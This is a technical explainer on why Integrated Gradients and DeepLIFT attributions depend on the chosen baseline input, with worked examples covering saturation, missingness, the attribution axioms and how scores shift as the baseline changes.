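# Why Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT need baseline inputs chosen for each domain

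## What is a baseline, and why does attribution need one?

Integrated Gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT are methods for explaining the output of a neural network. Given a single input, such as a photograph or a stretch of DNA, each method assigns a score to every part of it. The score is positive if that part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Researchers have used these scores on retinal scans, molecules, climate maps and text, often to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence.

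Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the network's output on the input with its output on a second input, called the baseline, and divide the difference among the features. The user has to choose the baseline, and one that makes sense for photographs may not make sense for DNA or a patient's blood test.

### Models, attributions and gradients

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one number, called the output. The features might be the colour intensities of an image's pixels, or the age and blood pressure in a medical record. The output is a score, such as the probability that a photograph shows a camera. A network that sorts pictures into a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, and each attribution concerns only one of them.

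An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to a particular model output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat this as a much narrower task than explanation in general, which can also use examples or rules. They also warn against reading attributions causally. If a patient's cholesterol receives a large attribution in a model of heart disease, this describes how the model calculated its output and does not show that lowering the cholesterol would help the patient.

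To compute attributions for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, people look at the weights. A deep network has no single weight per feature, but it does have a gradient for each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weight. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the main paper on Integrated Gradients, therefore treats the gradient multiplied by the feature's value as a reasonable starting point, then shows with a one-line example why it is inadequate.

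### Saturation

The example uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. ReLU returns its input when that input is positive and returns zero otherwise. The network has one feature, x:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0 the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the output is 0. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.5, and at x = 1 it is 1. For x above 1, the ReLU receives a negative number and returns 0, so the output stays at 1.

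At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and multiplying it by the feature's value still gives 0. Both results give x no credit, even though it is the network's only feature and the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2. This problem is called saturation, where a feature matters to the output but the gradient at the input is zero or close to it. Comparing x = 2 with a baseline of x = 0 avoids saturation because the outputs differ by 1, and the whole difference must be attributed to x.

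Saturation also occurs outside toy examples. In an earlier preprint, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for it in a 22-layer object-recognition network. They took thirty random images and dimmed each one by multiplying all its pixel intensities by a factor between 0 and 1. As the factor rose, the output for the top class climbed and then flattened in every image, in most cases by the time the factor reached about 0.2. The network's last step, which converts raw scores into probabilities, might explain part of this, but the raw scores flattened too. They guess that gradients go flat after the network has learned a feature well, which would make saturation normal in a good network.

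The same preprint has a picture that the network labels "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients lie to the left of the camera or above it. To check whether the network used this background, the researchers blacked out those regions and ran the network again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the pixels with high gradients seem to have hardly mattered. This is a single picture, and the check itself relied on black pixels to stand for missing ones.

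Deleting features one at a time is another approach, but it also has a saturation problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the main paper on DeepLIFT, describes a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either of them to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to reach the cap. One-at-a-time deletion therefore gives both inputs a contribution of zero, and so does the gradient. Compared with a baseline where both inputs are 0, the output is higher by 1, and that difference can be divided between the two inputs.

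### Linear models need a baseline too

So far the baseline may look like a repair for the awkward shape of neural networks. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, a paper on climate applications, argue that the need goes deeper, and they make the point with the simplest model there is. Suppose that

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the feature's value in the baseline. The familiar formula wᵢxᵢ also uses a baseline, one in which every x′ᵢ is zero.

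A made-up example shows how much an attribution can depend on the baseline. A model prices houses, in thousands of euros, at 2 per square metre of floor area plus 5 per room. It prices a house of 120 square metres with 6 rooms at 240 + 30 = 270. The average house in the town has 118 square metres and 3 rooms, which the model prices at 236 + 15 = 251.

| | Floor area | Rooms | Sum of contributions |
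|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 2 × (120 − 0) = 240 | 5 × (6 − 0) = 30 | 270 |
| Baseline of the average house | 2 × (120 − 118) = 4 | 5 × (6 − 3) = 15 | 19 |

With zero as the baseline, floor area accounts for nearly nine tenths of the price. With the average house as the baseline, the rooms account for most of the difference in price and floor area for little of it. Both rows are correct for the same model and the same house, but the first divides up the whole price and the second only the 19 thousand by which this house exceeds the average. A buyer who wants to know why the house costs more than its neighbours needs the second row, because the first would mislead them.

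This model has no saturation or hidden complexity, since anyone can read its weights. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the baseline is part of the attribution task, not the model, and that the task is ill-defined without one. They add that users often adopt a baseline without knowing it, because the algorithm has already fixed it. For example, multiplying the gradient by the feature's value amounts to a comparison with an input of all zeros, as Shrikumar and colleagues note in their 2017 paper.

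The plain gradient uses no baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the gradient describes the output only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Gradients also do not add up to a meaningful total, whereas the contributions in the table do. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions meant to add up always involve a point of comparison, whether or not anyone has stated it.

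### What it means for a feature to be absent

To blame something for an outcome, we compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Someone who blames frost for a pipe that burst on a cold night is comparing that night with the same night without frost, when the pipe would have held. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline this way in their 2017 paper. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found the same reasoning in 26 existing explanation methods, all of which simulate removing features in some way. They connect it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the nineteenth-century rule that one finds a cause by comparing two cases alike in every circumstance but one.

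In conversation, people can compare a frosty night with a frostless one without saying exactly what the frostless night was like. A model of burst pipes would need a specific temperature. One degree above freezing, the January average and the temperature of a summer night would all count as frostless, but the model may give a different output for each. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't help, because 0°C is the freezing point.

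Researchers use the term missingness for the problem of defining what it means for a feature to be absent when a model always needs some value for it. The mathematics behind Integrated Gradients comes from cooperative game theory. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains, a game has a defined value for any group of players, so any player can be left out. Most machine-learning models have no equivalent way to leave out a feature. The article gives the example of a model trained on health records that include blood sugar. A zero for that feature means a fatal blood sugar level, not a missing measurement, and a model that has correctly learned the danger of low blood sugar will respond accordingly.

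Images raise the same difficulty less obviously. Deleting a word from a sentence still leaves a string of words, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a conventional image network needs a complete rectangle of pixels. Removed pixels must therefore be replaced with something, and the researchers see no clear justification for any of the usual choices, whether black, noise or blur. The replacement can also affect the network's output. When they blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, the network's answers included "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", which reasonably describe the pattern of black squares. Once they had covered a quarter of an image, the network's answers generally had little to do with what remained visible.

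Some networks do not need a value for every feature. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a user can leave patches out entirely, and Jain and colleagues found that its answers then stayed sensible. This alone does not give Integrated Gradients a baseline, because the method follows the output as features move gradually from their baseline values to their actual ones, and a patch is either in the set or out of it. For other networks, users can fill in missing features with more elaborate replacements, such as averages over many plausible values or content from a separate generative model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists these and cautions that they are often complex and can introduce artifacts of their own.

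Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the gullet, where some disorders show up as a lack of normal pressure waves. A recording of all zeros therefore resembles illness more than health. They distinguish two standards for a baseline. It has basic missingness if the model's output for the disease is near neutral. It has semantic missingness if it is also a medically plausible recording that stays close to the patient's own, with only the signs of disease removed. To meet this stricter standard, a person or another model must be able to determine what a healthy version of the recording would look like.

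### Where the two methods came from

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) presented a preliminary version of DeepLIFT in *Not Just A Black Box* in May of that year. The group, at Stanford University, worked partly on genetics and tested the method on small photographs and artificial DNA sequences. In the DNA task, the network had to detect whether two short patterns occurred together. In the example shown, DeepLIFT picked out both patterns, while the gradient multiplied by the input missed one. Integrated Gradients followed in November 2016, in the Google preprint with the reflex camera. Both groups published fuller accounts in 2017, and most later work refers to these.

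In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues write that most deep networks have a natural baseline, an input on which the prediction is neutral, such as the black image for object recognition. Shrikumar and colleagues, who call the baseline a "reference", are more cautious. They write that "choosing a good reference would rely on domain-specific knowledge", and that it may sometimes be best to use several. They suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" In their own experiments, they used one kind of baseline for handwritten digits and another for DNA.

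Passing the obvious checks does not show that a baseline is good. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. This holds for every baseline, so a correct sum is no evidence of a good one. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend checking that the output on the baseline is near zero, but they explain that this is not enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until the network's output for "elephant" was exactly zero. The photograph would pass the check, but using it as the baseline for an elephant picture would leave traces of the altered microscope photograph in the attributions. They therefore also want the baseline to carry no signal. Whether an input carries a signal depends on what its numbers represent, and the network receives only the numbers,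 so the user has to choose the baseline using knowledge of the domain the data came from.

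## How do Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compute their scores?

Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the network's gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, compares each neuron's activation (its output value) in the two runs, and passes the differences back to the features.

### Integrated Gradients

To apply IG, a user moves gradually from the baseline to the input, changing all the features together, and records the gradients along the way. With a black baseline, for example, a photograph brightens steadily from black to its normal intensity. Write F for the model, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The attribution of feature i is

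IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and x′ + α(x − x′) is the point that fraction of the way along the straight line between them. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of F with respect to feature i, and the integral is the average of that gradient along the line. A feature's attribution is therefore its change from baseline to input, multiplied by its average gradient.

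Averaging gradients along the path gets around saturation, as the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, but on the line from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

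A computer can only evaluate the gradient at a limited number of points, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced ones:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, 2, …, m

With m = 5 in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the true integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the sum with the difference between the two outputs, and using more steps if the two do not roughly match.

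This check relies on completeness, which has a short proof. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule of calculus, g changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the gradients, each multiplied by the speed at which its feature moves:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the IG attributions, which therefore equals F(x) − F(x′).

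The proof needs the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line, but networks built from ReLUs have kinks where there is no gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed it was enough for the function to be continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point in the input space. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this assumption is too weak, because a line can run along a kink for its whole length. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so it has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit and whose gradient exists at almost every point of the particular line.

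Software still returns a gradient at a kink, where the gradient is undefined. A network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Most libraries set the ReLU's gradient at zero to 0, so x₂ would get all the credit. All the credit would go to x₁ if the programmer had written the equivalent ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. A baseline of (0, 0.5) would avoid the problem because the line from the baseline to the input would meet the kink only at the input.

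### The axioms, and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for experiments to test attribution methods. One test changes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls, but the output might fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This penalises a method for giving attribution to the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly, even if the network used the background. They could not think of a test that separated errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the data, so they wrote down axioms, or properties that a good method should have.

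| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution |
| Sensitivity(b), or dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′) |
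| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions |

IG satisfies all six, given the conditions on kinks, and so does the Shapley value, a method from game theory described below. Many other methods satisfy the first five. A path method adds up gradients along a straight or curved route from the baseline to the input. Take F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. If x₁ rises to 1 first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets all the credit. The reverse order gives all the credit to x₁. On the straight line, x₁ and x₂ rise together and get 0.5 each, as symmetry requires.

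In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues give a theorem that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the theorem. The symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so a method could follow the straight line in those cases, take another path in all others, and still satisfy the axiom. They concede that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. However, the method in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses an adaptive path instead of a straight line to reduce noise, and the paper includes a proof that this method also preserves symmetry.

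Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap by adding one more axiom, affine scale invariance. It requires the attributions to stay the same when, for example, someone converts a temperature feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in the input and the baseline and adjusts the model to match. Among path methods that move each feature in one direction only, IG is the only one that satisfies this axiom and preserves symmetry.

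The 2017 paper also claims that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. It takes this result from the economics of cost sharing, where participants split the bill for a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the claim is false as stated, because the economists assumed that a larger demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. In contrast, a network's output can fall as a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by also requiring that no feature gets a negative attribution if moving features from baseline to input can never lower the output. The remaining methods are averages over path methods that move each feature in one direction only.

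These repairs matter to anyone who prefers IG because of its uniqueness, but they do not help users choose a baseline. Every axiom takes an input and a baseline as given and restricts what the method may do with them. A user could pick a black image, a photograph of a different animal or static, and IG would satisfy all six axioms with any of them. Affine scale invariance only requires the user to convert the baseline along with the input, so it does not narrow the choice either.

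In cost sharing, as Lundstrom and colleagues explain, the baseline is the case in which nobody demands anything, which costs nothing. Economists therefore needed no rule for choosing a baseline, but users of IG often have no such obvious zero.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT first runs the network twice, once on the baseline and once on the input. The user chooses baseline values only for the features, and the baseline run produces a baseline activation for every later neuron. Each neuron's difference, written Δ, is its activation on the input minus its activation on the baseline. DeepLIFT then divides the output's difference, Δt, among the features.

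Shrikumar and colleagues do this one layer at a time, using quantities they call multipliers. If a neuron x contributes C to the difference in a later neuron t, its multiplier is

m(x, t) = C / Δx

This resembles a gradient, but for the whole step from baseline to input. They also define a chain rule for combining multipliers across layers. If x feeds into neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, which in turn feed into z, then

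m(x, z) = Σⱼ m(x, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, z)

DeepLIFT computes a multiplier for every feature in one backward pass from the output, then multiplies it by the feature's Δ to get the feature's attribution. It has three rules for computing the multiplier between a neuron and each of its immediate inputs.

The Linear rule covers neurons that compute a weighted sum, y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The constant b is the same in both runs, so it cancels.

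The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions with a single input, such as the ReLU. That input must account for the output's whole difference from its baseline value, Δy, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx, where Δx is the input's difference from its own baseline. Take the ReLU y = max(0, x − 10), with a baseline of x = 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1. Multiplying the gradient by the input assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the constant, although at x = 9.9 it assigns nothing to x. The Rescale rule gives x a contribution of 0.1, which shrinks smoothly to zero as x falls to 10. When Δx is nearly zero, the division becomes unreliable, and users can substitute the ordinary gradient.

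The RevealCancel rule is for cases where a neuron's inputs push in opposite directions. It splits Δx into a positive part Δx⁺, the sum of all the upward pushes, and a negative part Δx⁻, the sum of the downward ones. For a nonlinear function f whose input has the baseline value x⁰, the positive part contributes

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

The first bracket is the effect of the positive part, Δx⁺, on its own, and the second is its effect after the negative part, Δx⁻, has been added. RevealCancel averages the two. The formula for Δy⁻ is the same with the + and − superscripts swapped, and each part gets its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ or Δy⁻/Δx⁻.

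Rescale is sometimes a better choice than RevealCancel. Shrikumar and colleagues note that a neuron may have a threshold so that it ignores weak, noisy inputs. Rescale gives these inputs no credit if the neuron stays inactive, whereas RevealCancel may credit the positive ones with the effect they would have had alone. In the DNA experiments, the researchers got the cleanest scores by using Rescale on the convolutional layers, which scan for short local patterns, and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer, which combines the results. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) lists this combination as the default in version 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT software.

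Users must also decide which number in the network to explain. A classifier often ends with a sigmoid, a function that maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), where the sigmoid returns 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is almost 1, so x₁ gets an attribution of about 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is again almost 1, but each feature gets only about 0.25, even though x₁ has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the score before the sigmoid. IG has the same problem, because completeness means its attributions must add up to the same total.

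### One network worked by hand

The capped sum from the DeepLIFT paper is small enough to calculate in full. The network is

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Call the quantity inside the ReLU h = 1 − i₁ − i₂, and call the ReLU's output r, so that y = 1 − r. The two runs give these values:

| | On the baseline (0, 0) | On the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
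| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| r | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the input, h is negative, the ReLU is flat, and both gradients are zero.

IG follows a straight line from baseline to input, along which i₁ and i₂ both equal α, so h = 1 − 2α. While α is below 0.5, h is positive, y equals i₁ + i₂, and both gradients are 1. After that, both gradients are 0. Each gradient averages 0.5 over the whole line, and IG multiplies that average by the input's change of 1, so each attribution is 0.5.

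DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule works backward from the output. The multiplier is −1 from r to y, Δr/Δh = −1/−2 = 0.5 from h to r, and −1 (the weight) from each input to h. Their product is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input differs from its baseline by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. RevealCancel gives the same scores because both inputs lower h, so neither offsets the other.

The two methods agree here because h changes at a constant rate as the input moves along the straight line. The average slope of a curve between two points is its total rise divided by the distance covered, so the average gradient that IG uses equals the ratio Δr/Δh in the Rescale rule. This match is exact for any network with a single layer of ReLUs between weighted sums. In deeper networks, the inputs to later neurons no longer change at a constant rate, and the two methods can give different scores. *A General Taylor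 Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as IG applied layer by layer, and predicts similar results when there are few layers.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives conditions under which the methods are exactly or approximately equivalent. In its experiments, the methods' scores were very highly correlated, and many users have since treated the Rescale rule as a fast substitute for IG. That evidence may not apply to newer designs. Sarpong and Commey warn that the equivalence does not hold in networks that use attention, which language models use to relate words to one another, or some common ways of normalising or joining layers.

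### Same baseline, different answers

Reasonable methods can give different scores even when they use the same baseline. For example, let F = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). If x₁ is the number of left gloves and x₂ is the number of right gloves, then F is the number of complete pairs. The input gives one pair, and the scores should show how much each kind of glove contributed to it.

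On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so the output equals x₁ and the gradient of x₂ is zero. IG therefore assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues build the function as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). The ReLU receives 0 at (0, 0) and −2 at (1, 3), so it outputs 0 at both points and its multiplier is 0. The Rescale rule therefore also assigns everything to x₁.

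RevealCancel treats the ReLU's positive contribution, +1 from x₁, separately from its negative contribution, −3 from x₂. The positive contribution raises the ReLU's output by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second, so its average effect is Δy⁺ = 0.5. The negative contribution changes the output by 0 if added first and by −1 if added second, so Δy⁻ = −0.5. The final output is x₁ minus the ReLU's output, so x₁ scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

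The equal split is also the answer from the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Imagine that the features join one at a time, each switching from its baseline value to its actual value, and credit each feature with the change in output when it joins. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. With gloves, whichever kind joins first changes nothing and whichever joins second completes the pair, so each averages 0.5. For a set N of n features, where v(S) is the output when only the features in S have joined, the formula is

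φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways.

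Neither division of the glove credit is clearly wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the one-sided division misleading because it hides that both inputs matter. Sundararajan and colleagues call x₁ the critical variable and think that preferring one division over the other is somewhat subjective. IG credits the glove in short supply, which is useful to a buyer deciding which kind to stock up on. The Shapley value reflects that neither kind makes a pair without the other.

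Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked 52 participants how to divide 5 dollars among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The men had together earned one dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Across this and a second story about a sickness score, people's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with DeepLIFT or a third method. Lundberg and Lee did not test IG, which would give the first man all 5 dollars if the baseline is zero. The result shows how people like to share money, but they may want something else from an explanation of a medical scan.

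The equal split looks odd for other functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a product in which one feature appears a hundred times and another once. If both features are the same distance from the baseline, Shapley values credit them equally, while IG gives the first feature 100/101 of the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's split more equitable.

Lundberg and Lee also proposed Deep SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. It calculates Shapley values for each small component of a network, where this is easy, turns them into multipliers, and passes those backward with DeepLIFT's chain rule. The original version used the average of the data as its single baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019). They say that to explain an input against a whole population, users should calculate attributions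 for each baseline separately and then average them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also rejects the single average baseline for nonlinear models.

Neither DeepLIFT nor Deep SHAP gives exact Shapley values for a whole network. Chen and colleagues explain that the Rescale rule treats each nonlinear neuron correctly by itself, then divides the result among the neuron's inputs as though everything were linear. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT's scores as biased estimates of the Shapley values for one baseline. More computation would not remove this bias, because the rules themselves cause it.

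### Two networks that compute the same function

The main objection to DeepLIFT is that it breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two functions return the same output for every input, because both return 0 if x₁ is below 1 and their inner expressions are equal otherwise. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1), and the attributions are as follows.

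| | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| IG | x₁: 1.5, x₂: −0.5 | x₁: 1.5, x₂: −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | x₁: 1.5, x₂: −0.5 | x₁: 2, x₂: −1 |

All four pairs sum to 1, so the completeness check would not reveal a problem.

The networks differ in where they subtract the 1. Before that subtraction, x₁ raises the output by 3 and x₂ lowers it by 1, for a total change of 2. Network f subtracts the 1 after x₁ passes through its own ReLU. The outer ReLU then turns a change of 2 into a change of 1, so the Rescale rule halves both contributions. Network g subtracts the 1 from x₁ alone, inside its ReLU, so the rule cuts the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2 and leaves the contribution of x₂ unchanged.

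Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule. For gradients, the chain rule is a theorem, and it gives the same result whatever intermediate steps the network uses. It does not hold in general for finite differences. The differences cancel along a single chain of neurons, but when a neuron combines several inputs, the result depends on how earlier steps grouped them. Shrikumar and colleagues defined DeepLIFT's chain rule for multipliers so that the contributions add up to the correct total. This definition does not guarantee that different groupings give each input the same share.

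The baseline also affects this. With a baseline of (1, 0), the Rescale rule and IG both give scores of 2 and −1 for each network. The output on this baseline is still 0, but the line to the input no longer crosses a flat stretch, so there is no loss to be divided differently in the two networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues worry that two training runs could learn the same function with different internal weights and so produce different explanations. Their example shows that this can happen, but not how large the differences are in networks trained in practice. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* expects the differences to be slight and reports that DeepLIFT's default settings gave the best results in its own experiments on neurons inside a network. It still notes that some users may prefer an implementation-invariant method.

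DeepLIFT is faster than IG because it needs only one run on the baseline, one run on the input and one backward pass, while IG needs a gradient at every step along the line. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining image networks through concepts, supports both methods and also contrasts IG's repeated gradients with DeepLIFT's single estimate. The difference matters most when averaging over many baselines. With the 1,000 baselines that Chen and colleagues used for each explanation, DeepLIFT needs 1,000 backward passes, while IG at 50 steps per baseline would need 50,000.

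## How does changing the baseline change the scores?

Integrated Gradients (IG) scores a feature by multiplying its change from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, by its average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The baseline affects both factors, as well as the total that the scores add up to, F(x) − F(x′). A new baseline can therefore change every score even when the model and the input stay the same. DeepLIFT doesn't use a path, but its scores also depend on the baseline because it calculates its multipliers partly from the network's activations on the baseline.

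### One day's sales against three baselines

A market stall's revenue today is F = x₁x₂, where x₁ is the number of crates sold and x₂ is the price per crate in euros. The stall sold 2 crates at 3 euros each, so F is 6 euros. The gradient of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the point at fraction α of the line is (2α, 3α):

IG₁ = 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 2 × 1.5 = 3

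IG₂ = 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3 × 1 = 3

Now suppose that the stall sold 1 crate at 3 euros yesterday. With yesterday as the baseline, the points on the line are (1 + α, 3):

IG₁ = 1 × ∫₀¹ 3 dα = 3

IG₂ = 0 × ∫₀¹ (1 + α) dα = 0 × 1.5 = 0

A week ago it sold 4 crates at 1 euro each. From that baseline, the points are (4 − 2α, 1 + 2α):

IG₁ = −2 × ∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) dα = −2 × 2 = −4

IG₂ = 2 × ∫₀¹ (4 − 2α) dα = 2 × 3 = 6

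| Baseline | Crates | Price | Sum of scores | F(x) − F(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), nothing sold | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 − 0 |
| (1, 3), yesterday | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 − 3 |
| (4, 1), a week ago | −4 | 6 | 2 | 6 − 4 |

Crates and price tie in the first row, crates lead in the second, and price leads in the third. The score for crates also changes sign, because 2 crates is more than yesterday's number but fewer than the number a week ago. Using Shapley values instead would not resolve this disagreement, because they equal the IG scores in all three rows.

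In the second row, the price scores zero because it has not changed since yesterday, although its average gradient is 1.5. In any model, a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show why a method that satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom should behave this way. A feature's score per unit of change must stay between its lowest and highest gradients, so the score approaches zero as the change does. A zero may therefore mean only that the feature matches the baseline. In photographs, IG never highlights pixels that have the baseline's colour, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out.

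IG can divide the same total differently for different baselines. Suppose the baseline is (0, 5), a day when the stall sold no crates and asked 5 euros per crate. The output is 0, as it is for (0, 0), so both baselines pass the recommended check for an output near zero. But the scores are now 8 for crates and −2 for price, instead of 3 each.

### Gradients at inputs the model never saw

Points along the line are mixtures of the baseline and the input, and they may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Training does not directly constrain the network's behaviour at such points, but IG still includes their gradients in its scores. Sarpong and Commey warn that a straight line from a zero baseline may begin in an off-distribution region, where the model extrapolates.

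Two made-up functions show what can go wrong:

P = x₁ + x₂

Q = x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) × ReLU(1 − (x₁ + x₂)/8)

Suppose both features lie between 4 and 10 in all real data. Their sum is at least 8, so the ReLU returns 0, and P and Q agree on every real input. For the input (8, 8) and the baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ each score 8 under P, but under Q they score 10 and 6. The difference arises in the first half of the line, where both features are below 4 and Q's extra term affects the gradients. With a baseline of (4, 4), the line stays inside the range of the data, and each feature scores 4 under both functions.

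When IG starts from a black baseline, most of a photograph's total score usually comes from very dark versions of the image, because the path runs through the same dimmed images as the 2016 experiment, in which the output usually levelled off early. According to *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, noise in the gradients also accumulates along such paths, which leaves the attribution maps sparse and disconnected.

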